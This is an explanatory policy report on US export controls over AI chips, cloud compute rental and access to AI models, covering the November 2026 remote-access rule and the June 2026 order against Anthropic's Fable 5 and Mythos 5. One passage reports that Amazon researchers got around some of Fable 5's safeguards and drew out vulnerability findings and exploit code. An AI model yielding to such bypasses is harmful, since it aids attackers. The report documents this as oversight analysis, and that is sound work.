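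The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) classify a foreign person by their most recent citizenship or permanent residency. A woman born in China who later became a Canadian citizen therefore counts as Canadian. If she has a US green card, the EAR don't treat her as a foreign person. The State Department's rules on weapons technology are stricter and count every citizenship a person holds or has held.

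A Chinese student in Boston can run programs on a university's H200s without causing a deemed export, as long as nobody shows the student controlled technology, such as how to make the chips. When BIS introduced the AI chip controls in 2022, it exempted deemed exports from the new license requirement but left older anti-terrorism controls in place. An Iranian engineer in the United States could therefore need a license to see chip technology that a Chinese engineer could see without one. This is one of the few ways in which US chip rules are noticeably less strict for Chinese citizens than for Iranian citizens.

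Citizenship is usually easy to check, but it is a poor guide to loyalty. A rule based on citizenship restricts an Iranian dissident who has no ties to the government, but not a French citizen whom Chinese intelligence has recruited. A June 2026 US order on access to AI models also relied on nationality.

### What a seller must know and check

Some export rules, including the November 2026 rule on data centers, apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of a fact, such as the buyer's plan to use the goods in a weapon. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that something is true. Officials can infer that awareness if a seller ignores facts it knows or avoids learning others.

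Suppose a trading company in Kuala Lumpur, founded three months ago, orders 500 AI servers. It has no data center, won't name its customer and wants delivery to a warehouse. If the seller ships the servers without asking questions, it can't later defend itself by saying that nobody told it they were going to China.

Other rules apply whatever the seller knew, including the Entity List and, when it is in force, the Affiliates Rule. A seller who makes an honest mistake about ownership can still face a civil penalty, although BIS considers what the seller knew when setting the amount. Criminal cases require a willful violation and carry a sentence of up to 20 years in prison.

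BIS can also publish warnings that make it harder for companies to claim they didn't know about a violation. In May 2025 it announced that Huawei's Ascend AI chips had probably been made in violation of US controls, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance*. The EAR forbid companies from dealing in goods they know are connected to a violation, so a company that uses Ascend chips after the warning takes a legal risk.

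A careful seller of AI chips would usually take these steps:

1. Check every party to the sale, including shippers and middlemen, against the government's lists.
2. Find out where the chips will be and where the buyer has its headquarters.
3. Trace the owners up to the ultimate parent, and record the size of each stake.
4. Ask what the chips are for and whether other people will use them.
5. Resolve any red flags before shipping, or apply for a license.

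The third step is often the hardest, because some countries keep company ownership secret. Under the Affiliates Rule, a seller who knows that a listed company owns part of a buyer, but can't find out how much, has to apply for a license or find an exception. This gives buyers a strong incentive to disclose who owns them, though it may also prevent some honest buyers from completing a purchase.

Customer checks work only if staff act on what they find. In July 2025 the American company Cadence agreed to plead guilty to supplying chip design tools to China's National University of Defense Technology, which BIS had listed in 2015. Employees at Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew that a customer with a different name was the university. The penalties came to more than $140 million.

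### An ownership chain from Shenzhen to Dubai

Suppose a company in Shenzhen owns 60 percent of a company in Singapore, which owns 60 percent of a company in Dubai. There are two ways to measure the Shenzhen company's interest in the Dubai company.

One way to apply the 50 percent threshold to the Dubai company is to multiply the stakes. The Shenzhen company's share of any profits the Dubai company pays out is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, or 36 percent, which is below the threshold. The other way is to check each link separately. The Shenzhen company owns a majority of the Singapore company, which owns a majority of the Dubai company, so under this method the restriction extends to the Dubai company.

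Both the Treasury rule and the Affiliates Rule assess ownership one link at a time. This reflects how companies are controlled, because the Shenzhen company can choose the Singapore company's board, which can choose the Dubai company's board. If the chain had two more links of 60 percent, multiplying the shares would give about 13 percent, but the Shenzhen company could still control the last company in the chain.

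| Test | Result for the Dubai company |
|---|---|
| Location | Needs a license for AI chips, because the United Arab Emirates is in D:4 |
| Headquarters | Not restricted as a Chinese company |
| Ultimate parent | Presumption of denial, if the Shenzhen company counts as its ultimate parent |
| Affiliates Rule | Restricted if the rule is in force and the Shenzhen company is on a covered list |
| Treasury rule | Blocked if the Treasury has blocked the Shenzhen company |
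| Anthropic's policy | Barred if Anthropic goes link by link, and probably barred anyway because of Chinese control |

Checking ownership one link at a time can also miss a company that multiplying the stakes would catch. Suppose a listed company owns 25 percent of a chipmaker directly, plus 45 percent of a holding company that owns another 60 percent of the chipmaker. Multiplication puts the listed company's total stake at 0.45 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 0.52, or 52 percent. Under the link-by-link method, the holding company isn't restricted because the listed company owns less than half of it, so only the direct 25 percent counts. The chipmaker is therefore not automatically restricted, though a careful seller would still see a red flag.

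### Two minority owners

A data center company has its headquarters in Poland. A Chinese company owns 30 percent, a Russian company owns 25 percent and Polish investors own the rest. Owners from two of the four states therefore together hold 55 percent.

The ultimate parent test probably doesn't cover the company, because neither foreign owner has a majority and they have different home countries. The AI OVERWATCH Act refers to "the ultimate parent company", in the singular, and doesn't provide for adding stakes together. A Chinese and a Russian investor could use this gap on purpose, although each would have to trust the other and their Polish partners.

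The Affiliates Rule would restrict the company only if both foreign owners were on the lists it covers, though they could be on different lists. If BIS had listed the Chinese owner and the Treasury had blocked the Russian owner under a program that the rule covers, their stakes of 30 and 25 percent would add up to 55 percent, and the stricter of the two owners' restrictions would apply to the company. The Treasury counts only the stakes of parties it has blocked itself, so its total would be 25 percent and the company would remain free to do business under the Treasury's rule.

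Anthropic would probably refuse the company, because Anthropic's policy refers to "companies" in unsupported "regions" without distinguishing between countries. Adding up stakes makes most sense if the owners are likely to act together, but a Chinese carmaker and a Russian bank may have little in common other than being on an American list.

### An Iranian student in Canada

An Iranian doctoral student in Toronto wants to train a model on her university's Nvidia chips. The chips are in Canada and the university is headquartered there, so US chip rules don't stop her from using them.

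US export controls treat an Iranian student at a Canadian university differently depending on her immigration status. If she has a temporary study permit, she counts as Iranian, and the university may need a US license before her supervisor can show her controlled US chipmaking technology. Once she becomes a permanent resident of Canada, she counts as Canadian. Published research is exempt in either case.

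The Treasury embargo covers services to Iran and its government rather than to every Iranian, so an American company can generally sell a chatbot subscription to an Iranian citizen living in Toronto. If she logs in while visiting Iran, the embargo applies and the company needs an exemption or a license.

### A Russian-founded company in Cyprus

Suppose a Russian founder moves an AI company from Moscow to Cyprus and keeps 70 percent of the shares. If its managers and staff really move, the company is no longer headquartered in Russia, because the headquarters tests apply to companies regardless of their shareholders' citizenship. But if the Treasury has blocked the founder, the company is blocked too because of the 70 percent stake.

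Nebius is an example of such a separation. In July 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian businesses, keeping a cloud computing business headquartered in Amsterdam, and it later renamed itself Nebius. In September 2025 Microsoft agreed to buy at least $17.4 billion of computing from Nebius. A rule based on where a company began would have denied American customers a useful supplier.

Moving a company's headquarters out of Russia removes fewer restrictions if its engineers stay in Moscow. Sending them controlled technology is still an export to Russia, even if their employment contracts are Cypriot. A seller should also ask whether the company still shares staff or computers with a Russian business.

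When BIS wrote the headquarters test in 2023, Cyprus was in D:5 because of a 1987 US arms embargo, which Washington has since suspended a year at a time. BIS exempted Cyprus from the location test because it was also in a less restricted country group, but the May 2026 guidance on headquarters doesn't mention an exemption. While Cyprus is in D:5, a literal reading would restrict every company headquartered there, including those with no Russian connection. BIS almost certainly didn't intend this, and could fix it by adding a sentence.

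### A North Korean worker with a false identity

A restricted user can pass a company's checks by using a false identity. For example, a North Korean programmer working remotely from China might get a job at a Texas software company with an American name, an Ohio address and a stolen Social Security number. He would count as a restricted user under almost every test, but the company applies those tests to the identity he gave.

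If a company gives controlled source code to a North Korean employee in China, it has sent the code to China and released it to a North Korean, without a license for either. Paying him may also violate Treasury sanctions. Nationality checks depend heavily on what people report about themselves. BIS's *Deemed Export FAQs*, for example, tell license applicants to enter the country where a foreign employee "claims citizenship". An employer wouldn't file that application for someone who claims to be American.

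In July 2025 a US court sentenced Christina Chapman, of Arizona, to eight and a half years in prison for helping North Korean workers get jobs at more than 300 American companies. The companies sent laptops to her home, where she kept them running so the workers appeared to be in the United States.

Adding North Korea to another country list would not expose such workers. Employers are more likely to catch them by interviewing applicants on camera, comparing their faces with their identity documents and looking closely at requests to send a laptop to an unexpected address. Employers can also give new employees access only to the code they need, which limits the loss if the checks miss someone.

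## Renting computing power from outside a restricted country

For most of the history of cloud computing, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) did not cover renting chips abroad, even by Chinese companies that the United States had stopped from buying the same chips. On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted some of these rentals with a rule that depends on how much computing power a data center supplies to companies from embargoed countries. The rule's limit restricts Chinese developers of large models. A Russian bank or an Iranian laboratory could rent a useful amount of computing power without reaching it, though sanctions might still prevent the rental.

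### Why renting was not an export

BIS explained its position in advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about the rules. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) quotes the main ones. In 2009 BIS decided that if a customer uses rented computers to produce controlled technology and then sends it abroad, the customer is responsible and "the provider of the computational capacity would not be the 'exporter'". In 2014 it added that a company that lets foreign customers run software on its servers is not exporting the software if they can't download it.

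These opinions were uncontroversial while few people thought of computing power as a strategic good. After BIS restricted AI chips in 2022, they meant a Chinese company could legally rent a chip that no one could legally sell to it. *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an early example in which iFlyTek, a Chinese speech recognition company that BIS had put on the Entity List in 2019, gained access to Nvidia A100s by renting through third parties.

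Renting computing power from abroad became more common, and *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a California think tank, called cloud access "a path of least resistance" for restricted companies. The best-known supplier is Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese customers from data centers in Southeast Asia. It is also suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, according to the Associated Press article *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). Before November, only diverting the chips would clearly have broken US law.

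BIS had generally not restricted the renting of computing power, with one exception. In May 2025 it warned that exporters might need a license if they knew a cloud company would use the chips to train a model for Chinese weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, but training for ordinary commercial purposes remained legal.

### Who has the power to regulate renting

Many members of Congress believed that BIS needed a new law to restrict remote access further. Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, said that BIS "has no authority to require a license" when foreigners use American chips remotely. The Export Control Reform Act covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, none of which closely resembles renting computing power.

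The other view is that BIS can regulate renting indirectly. A new end use counts as an in-country transfer even if the chip doesn't change hands. A chip in Malaysia that is subject to the EAR remains so after the sale. BIS can therefore make the sale depend on who will rent the chip, and can treat a new kind of customer as a new end use. The November rule takes this approach. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the rule "materially narrows" the old opinions without entirely overturning them.

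The indirect approach is difficult to apply to a data center that already had its chips and Chinese customers before the rule, because if it continues as before, it is hard to identify an export or transfer. Morrison Foerster describes some of BIS's statements about the legal status of such earlier arrangements as "contestable". A company would still find it difficult to contest them in court, because the 2018 act exempts BIS's decisions from most review under the Administrative Procedure Act, the law companies normally use to challenge regulations.

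The indirect approach also seems not to cover data centers inside the United States. When a Chinese company rents a chip in a Virginia data center, no export, reexport or foreign transfer takes place, because the chip never leaves the country. Controlling that access probably requires Congress to act.

### The Remote Access Security Act

The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS direct authority over renting computing power. The House first passed a version in September 2024, but it stalled in the Senate. Representative Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, reintroduced it in April 2025. Senators McCormick and Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat, introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and the House passed Lawler's bill 369 to 22 on January 12, 2026. In March 2026 the House bill was in the Senate Banking Committee, and in mid-November the Associated Press reported only that it had passed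 the House.

The act would add "remote access" to the activities that BIS can license and penalize. It defines the term as a foreign person's use of an item over a network from a different location, if the Secretary of Commerce determines that the use could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy. The item could be in the United States or abroad, as long as it is under US jurisdiction.

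The definition names no countries. BIS would have to decide which customers need a license for which items, and how to review applications. It could apply the rules to all of Country Group D:5, to the four states or to China alone. Latham & Watkins points out that the rules could also extend well beyond AI chips, because the definition covers any item subject to the EAR. The Senate version gives more guidance, mentioning the training of AI models that could help with weapons of mass destruction, offensive cyber operations or abusive surveillance.

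Wise (2026), in *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries' Remote Access*, warns that the act could significantly disrupt cloud companies, which have based their compliance systems on the old opinions for nearly twenty years. American Action Forum's *AI Export Controls*, written about the 2024 version, predicted that the bill would hold back AI development both in the United States and abroad. The size of either effect would depend on BIS's regulations. A license requirement for large training runs would affect few customers, while one for any foreign use of a controlled chip would affect many.

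The negotiated defense bill for fiscal 2027 would require the Commerce Department to control remote access. If Congress passes it, companies would have much less reason to argue that the November rule exceeds BIS's authority.

### Making cloud companies identify their customers

Any control on renting computing power depends on the data center knowing who its customers are. Banks have had to verify their customers' identities for decades under "know your customer" rules, but a cloud customer may need little more than an email address and a credit card to sign up.

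In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American cloud companies to identify their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. The department published a proposal three years later. The proposal would also have required the companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models with the potential to help in cyberattacks. The Asia Group's *Updated U.S. Export Controls on Advanced Chips Seek to Close Loopholes* (2024) shows that the rules were still a proposal in December 2024.

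A bill by Representative Josh Gottheimer (2026), a New Jersey Democrat, would require the department to issue such rules within 180 days, which suggests that it had not finished them. Congress has not enacted the bill. American cloud companies would have to verify every foreign customer's identity and tell the intelligence agencies when a "specified foreign entity" used their service. The bill takes this term from a tax law on clean energy credits, which relies on section 4872, so the term refers to the four states.

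The tax definition covers companies from those countries and also their citizens, except citizens who are also American or hold green cards. The Iranian doctoral student in Toronto would therefore count if she rented a server from Amazon, although she can use her university's chips without a license. Amazon would have to report her but could keep serving her. The bill would ban a customer only if the Commerce Department found that the customer was using the service for malicious cyber activity. A Chinese company that trained an ordinary commercial model would face no ban, even though the bill's title refers to training AI models.

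### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its rule on November 16, as President Trump left for a trip to Asia on which he expected to meet Xi Jinping. The week before, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that the Commerce Department was late in restricting chip exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. The BIS press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually attributes the agency's own rule to others, stating that it was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

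The main provision, section 744.24, requires a license to send advanced AI chips or servers to a data center if the seller knows the data center will supply "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a D:5 country. Significant means more than 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) measure of a chip's speed multiplied by bit length. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), the text of the rule, adds that access can be direct or indirect, so the limit still applies if a Singapore reseller rents the chips and then rents them to a developer in Shenzhen.

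Suppose an operator in Frankfurt buys 4,000 H200s and rents 500 of them to a company from Hangzhou. The Chinese customer has access to about 7.9 million TPP, so the rule requires no license. Three later events could change this:

- The customer expands to 900 chips, or 14.2 million TPP. This is a change of use, and the operator now needs a license even though the chips have not moved. The same would apply to a company that had bought the data center in the meantime.
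- The operator connects the Frankfurt site to one in Warsaw, where the same customer rents 300 chips. BIS adds up the computing power of "linked" data centers, meaning sites networked to share work and data as a single system. The total is 12.7 million TPP.
- Volvo Cars, which counts as Chinese because of its parent, rents 300 chips in Frankfurt to train driving software. The combined total is again 12.7 million, but it is less clear that the limit applies.

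The third case is uncertain because BIS's introduction to the rule refers in one place to computing power for "an entity" and in others to computing power for "companies". If BIS counts each customer separately, an operator could rent 700 H200s to each of ten Chinese developers. If it adds up their computing power, the tenth customer may need a license because of what the other nine have rented. Morrison Foerster advises companies to comment on the threshold and on how BIS adds up computing power. It also suggests that operators consider keeping chips for D:5 customers separate from their other chips.

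BIS reviews license applications case by case. The rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that chooses which products or videos to show a user, because BIS does not consider them a comparable security threat. The exemption matters a great deal to companies such as ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent.

Data centers that were already above the limit when BIS published the rule have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license. Those that don't get one "face future export restrictions", which means BIS is threatening to refuse them new chips. BIS does not say that continuing the service is itself a violation. An operator that buys the latest Nvidia hardware every year can hardly ignore this threat, but one that has finished buying could keep its Chinese customers and accept the restrictions. The provision is in tension with the May 2026 guidance described in Hogan Lovells'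 *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* (2026), which let data centers keep using chips they had received without a required license.

### Five more countries

The rule separately requires a license for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are. BIS says these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Secretary of Commerce can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

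Buyers with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt only if the seller reports the shipment. With that report, Microsoft can build a data center in Malaysia without a license, while a German cloud company would need one. The exemption doesn't cover the rule on renting, so Microsoft would still need a license to supply a Chinese company with more than 12 million TPP from its Malaysian data center.

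BIS also warns that countries that tolerate evasion could face consequences including import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. Singapore and Malaysia had both announced investigations the week before. Singapore was investigating possible false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia's trade ministry said the country would "not allow itself to be used to get around export controls".

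The rule also requires chip factories to presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they can show otherwise. BIS allows fewer ways to rebut this presumption if the designer is from a country to which exports of such chips require a license. Without this part of the rule, a Chinese company that could no longer rent Nvidia chips abroad might have tried to have its own designs made there.

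### What 12 million TPP can do

The number of chips needed to pass the threshold depends on the model:

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to pass 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 |

A customer can therefore rent 757 H200s, or about 95 servers, without bringing a data center over the limit. If we again assume that chips reach 40 percent of their peak speed, these could train Llama 3 8B in 27 days. Training Llama 3.1 405B would take four years, and training Grok 4 would take more than 50.

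The limit looks less tight when compared with the training of DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip hours to train it on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have nearly the same TPP as the H200. On 757 chips the same work would take about five months, though the reported hours leave out earlier experiments. V3 was one of the best open models of its time but is now far behind the leading models.

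The threshold limits how many chips a customer can use at once, but not for how long. A customer could rent 757 H200s for ten months without exceeding the limit and get the same number of calculations as from renting 7,570 for one month, which would be ten times the limit. This makes sense if BIS mainly wants to slow Chinese developers, since a model that takes ten times as long to train may be out of date by the time it is finished.

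The Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have been looser in this respect, letting a buyer in most middle-tier countries import 26.9 million TPP a year without a license, enough for about 1,700 H200s.

### Three customers

Suppose three customers from D:5 countries each want to rent H200s from an operator in Frankfurt that has no other customers from those countries:

| Customer | H200s | TPP | Share of the threshold |
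|---|---|---|---|
| Large Chinese AI company | 5,000 | 79.2 million | 660 percent |
| Russian bank | 600 | 9.5 million | 79 percent |
| Small Iranian laboratory | 16 | 0.25 million | 2 percent |

The Chinese company is the customer BIS had in mind. The operator would need a license before buying chips to serve it, and might prefer to turn it away. The company could rent 700 chips from each of seven unrelated operators to keep every data center below the limit, but training one model across seven distant sites is slow and difficult. If the company connected the sites well enough to train on them together, BIS could argue that they were linked. Splitting the chips works better for running a finished model, because each site can serve its own users.

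The company could also say it wanted the chips for product recommendations, and operators usually can't see what their customers are computing. An operator that accepted the explanation without checking might be ignoring a red flag, but the rule gives it a strong commercial reason to believe the customer.

The Russian bank stays under the limit. It would have about half the computing power of Yandex's three prewar supercomputers combined, enough to train Llama 3 8B in about five weeks. US export rules would bar the bank from getting even one H200 of its own. Sanctions are the more serious obstacle to renting, since the Treasury has blocked most of Russia's largest banks, and foreign companies that help a blocked bank risk sanctions themselves. A smaller bank that isn't under sanctions could rent more easily.

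An ordinary Russian bank might also try to rent computing power from a Chinese company. The January 2026 rule on H200 sales, published in the Federal Register, requires Chinese buyers to screen their own customers to prevent remote access by "unauthorized parties". It gives parties barred under the EAR's end-user rules as an example, and the bank may not be one of them.

The threshold is irrelevant to the Iranian laboratory because it can download a model and adapt it. Training even Llama 3 8B from scratch on its 16 chips would take three and a half years. By the same formula, further training of an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million word fragments of Persian text would take those chips about 13 minutes. A server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes of memory, enough to run a model as large as Sberbank's 702-billion-parameter GigaChat 3 Ultra at 8 bits per parameter.

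The Treasury's embargo bars American cloud companies from serving an Iranian laboratory. It doesn't bind an independent German operator in the same way, though many such operators would refuse an Iranian customer for fear of US penalties. If the laboratory used a front company in Dubai, the operator would probably not check an order for two servers very closely.

The November rule therefore formally treats all D:5 countries alike but mainly restricts China. BIS says it wants to stop computing power from supporting cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development, as well as the training of advanced models. A threshold of 12 million TPP suits the last aim much better than the others, because cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development may need only a few chips. BIS could set a lower limit for Russia, Iran and North Korea, as it does for other goods. Operators would then have to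 check the owners of very small customers, which might cost more than those customers pay. A North Korean group using a stolen identity would still pass the check.

### Objections from both sides

Lawyers have objected to both the rule's contents and how BIS made it. Johnson notes that BIS issued all 132 pages without first giving notice or taking public comment. Companies can comment until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect and about four weeks before the deadline for existing services. Morrison Foerster says some of the changes were unexpected and will have "major implications for a broad set of industries". Operators in Southeast Asia perhaps have the strongest complaint, because they compete with exempt American companies for the same customers.

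Many lawmakers think US controls are still too weak, the Associated Press reports. The review policy partly supports their view. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore faces the presumption of denial, but BIS decides case by case if an independent operator there wants to buy 1,000 H200s and rent them to the same company. Officials could refuse both applications, but a later administration could approve the operator's without changing the rule.

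IST criticized the policy as a whole, writing that two developments in January 2026 sent "mixed signals" about what the United States wanted to achieve: the administration opened a route for H200 sales to China, and the House voted to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to such chips. That combination is still in place. A Chinese developer that can't rent 800 H200s in Frankfurt may be able to buy them for a data center in Shanghai, where American officials would find it much harder to learn what it does with them. China's government has discouraged such purchases and currently does more than US law to prevent them.

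## Access to AI models

A developer that can't buy or rent enough chips to train a large model may still be able to use one that someone else has trained. It can run a copy of the model's weights, or send questions to the model on its owner's servers through a website or a programming interface (API), which connects the model to other software. It can also save the answers in bulk and use them for distillation.

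The US government has never enforced an export control written specifically for model weights or distillation, and it restricted the use of hosted models for only 18 days, in June 2026. American AI companies have done more than the government to keep their models out of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

| What a restricted user gets | Whether the developer can take it back | Export control written for it, December 2026 |
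|---|---|---|
| Weights | No | None |
| Use of a hosted model | Yes, by closing the account | None |
| Outputs for distillation | No, but it can stop further collection | None, though the BLADE Act would add penalties |

The general embargoes on Iran and North Korea still apply, as do the restrictions on companies that BIS has listed by name.

### The first attempts to control weights

In May 2024, House members from both parties introduced the ENFORCE Act. It would have let BIS require licenses to export AI systems that could, for example, help people build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The sponsors also wanted to remove legal obstacles to controlling published models. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill that month, but Congress never passed it.

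Reuters reported at about the same time that the Commerce Department was considering controls on unpublished models, with China and Russia in mind. Officials were looking at a threshold from a 2023 executive order, which required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations.

In January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) put certain model weights in a new export class, 4E091. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025), the class covers closed-weight (unpublished) models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That threshold is about 2.6 times the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B and a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

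The rule required a license to send such weights to most of the world. Its main exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of the 18 top-tier allies. They could keep weights in other countries, except Macau and those in Country Group D:5, if the data center met security standards. The rule also covered weights produced abroad on controlled chips. If a French company had trained a large enough model on Nvidia chips in Paris, it would have needed a US license to send the weights to a Brazilian customer.

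Under the rule's conditions, vetted data center operators could offer API access to models, unless the US government later restricted such access from data centers in the United States. So the rule itself would not have stopped a company in Shenzhen from sending questions to a model whose weights it couldn't obtain.

The rule also did not apply to weights that a developer published on purpose, in line with the usual treatment of published software. BIS left out unpublished models weaker than the best published one as well, because a foreign buyer could download the better model. Since publication was exempt, a developer would have needed a license to send its weights privately to a bank in India, but not to post them for anyone to download.

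BIS never enforced the rule, and in November 2026 it removed 4E091 altogether, as Morrison Foerster reports. Unpublished weights that fit no other class are now probably EAR99. An exporter would still need a license to send them to Iran or North Korea, but usually not to an ordinary Chinese company. OpenAI and Anthropic avoid selling such a company a copy of their best models mainly out of self-interest, because the buyer could run the model indefinitely and study how it works.

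### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against its use in hacking, and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software flaws.

Three days later, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a license for certain transactions. Anthropic had to apply for a license before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The order took effect immediately, and Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to the Miami Herald.

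The order allowed Americans to keep using both models. But Anthropic announced the same day, in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, that it was disabling them for every customer. It later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time". Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick gave no factual reason in the letter, though he cited laws on technology that a hostile military could use for intelligence. The concern came from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. An administration official also blamed Anthropic's response to the concerns, according to *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI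 models* (Lawrence, 2026). A person close to the company told the Miami Herald that the government had tested and approved Fable 5 before its release. Both accounts could be true, since Amazon's report seems to have reached officials only after the launch.

Anthropic replied that the flaws shown in the demonstration it had seen were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any trick. The company argued that no leading developer could release a new model if the government recalled models for such narrow failures. It said the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set by statute.

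Anthropic then tested other models on the tasks in Amazon's report. Several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could reproduce the exploit, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its small models. Anthropic had an interest in this result, but Cybersecurity Dive reports that a coalition of leading cybersecurity experts had made the same argument.

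The government lifted the restrictions in stages. On June 26 Lutnick removed the license requirement on Mythos 5 for organizations named in an annex to a new letter, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's foreign staff. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he had decided that safeguards against diversion were suitable. The restrictions on Fable 5 remained until June 30, when a third letter withdrew the license requirement for both models (Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026)). Users regained access to Fable 5 on July 1, while Mythos 5 remained limited to approved partners.

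Meanwhile, Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models, staff to work with government testers, and computing power for joint research. The order led to these changes, though a request might have been enough. Around the same time, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request (Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

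Officials from several departments normally review license policy, but Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that no such review had taken place. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said none was required.

### Whether using a model is an export

Commerce relied on two provisions, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first, in the Export Control Reform Act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told the Miami Herald that the department had never used this provision before. The second, section 744.22 of the EAR, covers military intelligence users in a short list of countries that includes China, Russia, North Korea and Iran. Lutnick also used it to restrict Canadians and Germans.

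Both provisions rest on the assumption that something leaves the country or reaches a foreigner, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this assumption is their weak point. Inside the United States, a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code to a foreign person. Fable 5's users see its answers but not its weights, design or code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely having potential access to technology is not a release, and its cloud computing opinions had treated similar services as outside the rules.

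The government's best reply would be that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, so access amounts to release. The essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, but the EAR don't treat giving a foreigner the finished program in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation now happens in practice. But distillation takes a huge number of questions, and the order applied even to someone who asked only one.

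The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested another theory, that a model's individual answers could be controlled technology if they contained information needed to make a controlled item. This would cover instructions for making part of a missile, but it wouldn't easily support a ban on all use of a model, including requests for recipes.

The essay also suggests that Anthropic could use the EAR's exception for published software as a defense. This defense seems weaker, because the exception covers software that the public can obtain, and Anthropic's customers never get a copy of Fable 5.

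An American legal technology company with employees in Canada sued on June 23, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its powers. Commerce withdrew the order a week later. Congress could settle whether Commerce has this power by passing the Remote Access Security Act. However, the bill's definition refers to items under US jurisdiction, and lawyers could still argue about whether a model is one.

### Checking nationality

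An order that named only the four states would probably have had the same immediate effect. To cut off Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian citizens, Anthropic would still have had to determine every user's nationality, and it described Fable 5 as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. A company can estimate a user's location from an internet address in a fraction of a second, but the connection data doesn't include nationality.

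Asking for identity documents would help only partly, because they don't always show whether a user is restricted. Someone in Boston with a Chinese passport may have a green card and therefore not be restricted, and a restricted person can hold a Massachusetts driver's license. A company would need immigration records or a reliable declaration from the user. If its checks were wrong for 1 percent of users, it would misclassify one million out of every 100 million.

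Many people also use a model through another company's product. Suppose an American bank builds Fable 5 into its customer service software. Anthropic knows who the bank is, but not who its customers are or which of its programmers are Indian citizens. The bank would have to check their nationality, and Anthropic would have to trust the results. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality.

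The June 26 letter is the best evidence that the original approach was unworkable. In it, Lutnick approved organizations by name and let all their employees, including foreign ones, use Mythos 5. A power company, for example, knows who its employees are and can discipline them, so the government could rely on it instead of checking each person's citizenship. Approving whole organizations is practical for a powerful model with a few hundred institutional users but harder for a public chatbot.

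With several months' notice, a developer could have asked users to declare their nationality and kept the model running. Honest users would have told the truth, including Iranian students who posed no danger, but the North Korean workers who get American jobs with stolen identities would have lied.

### What the BLADE Act would do about distillation

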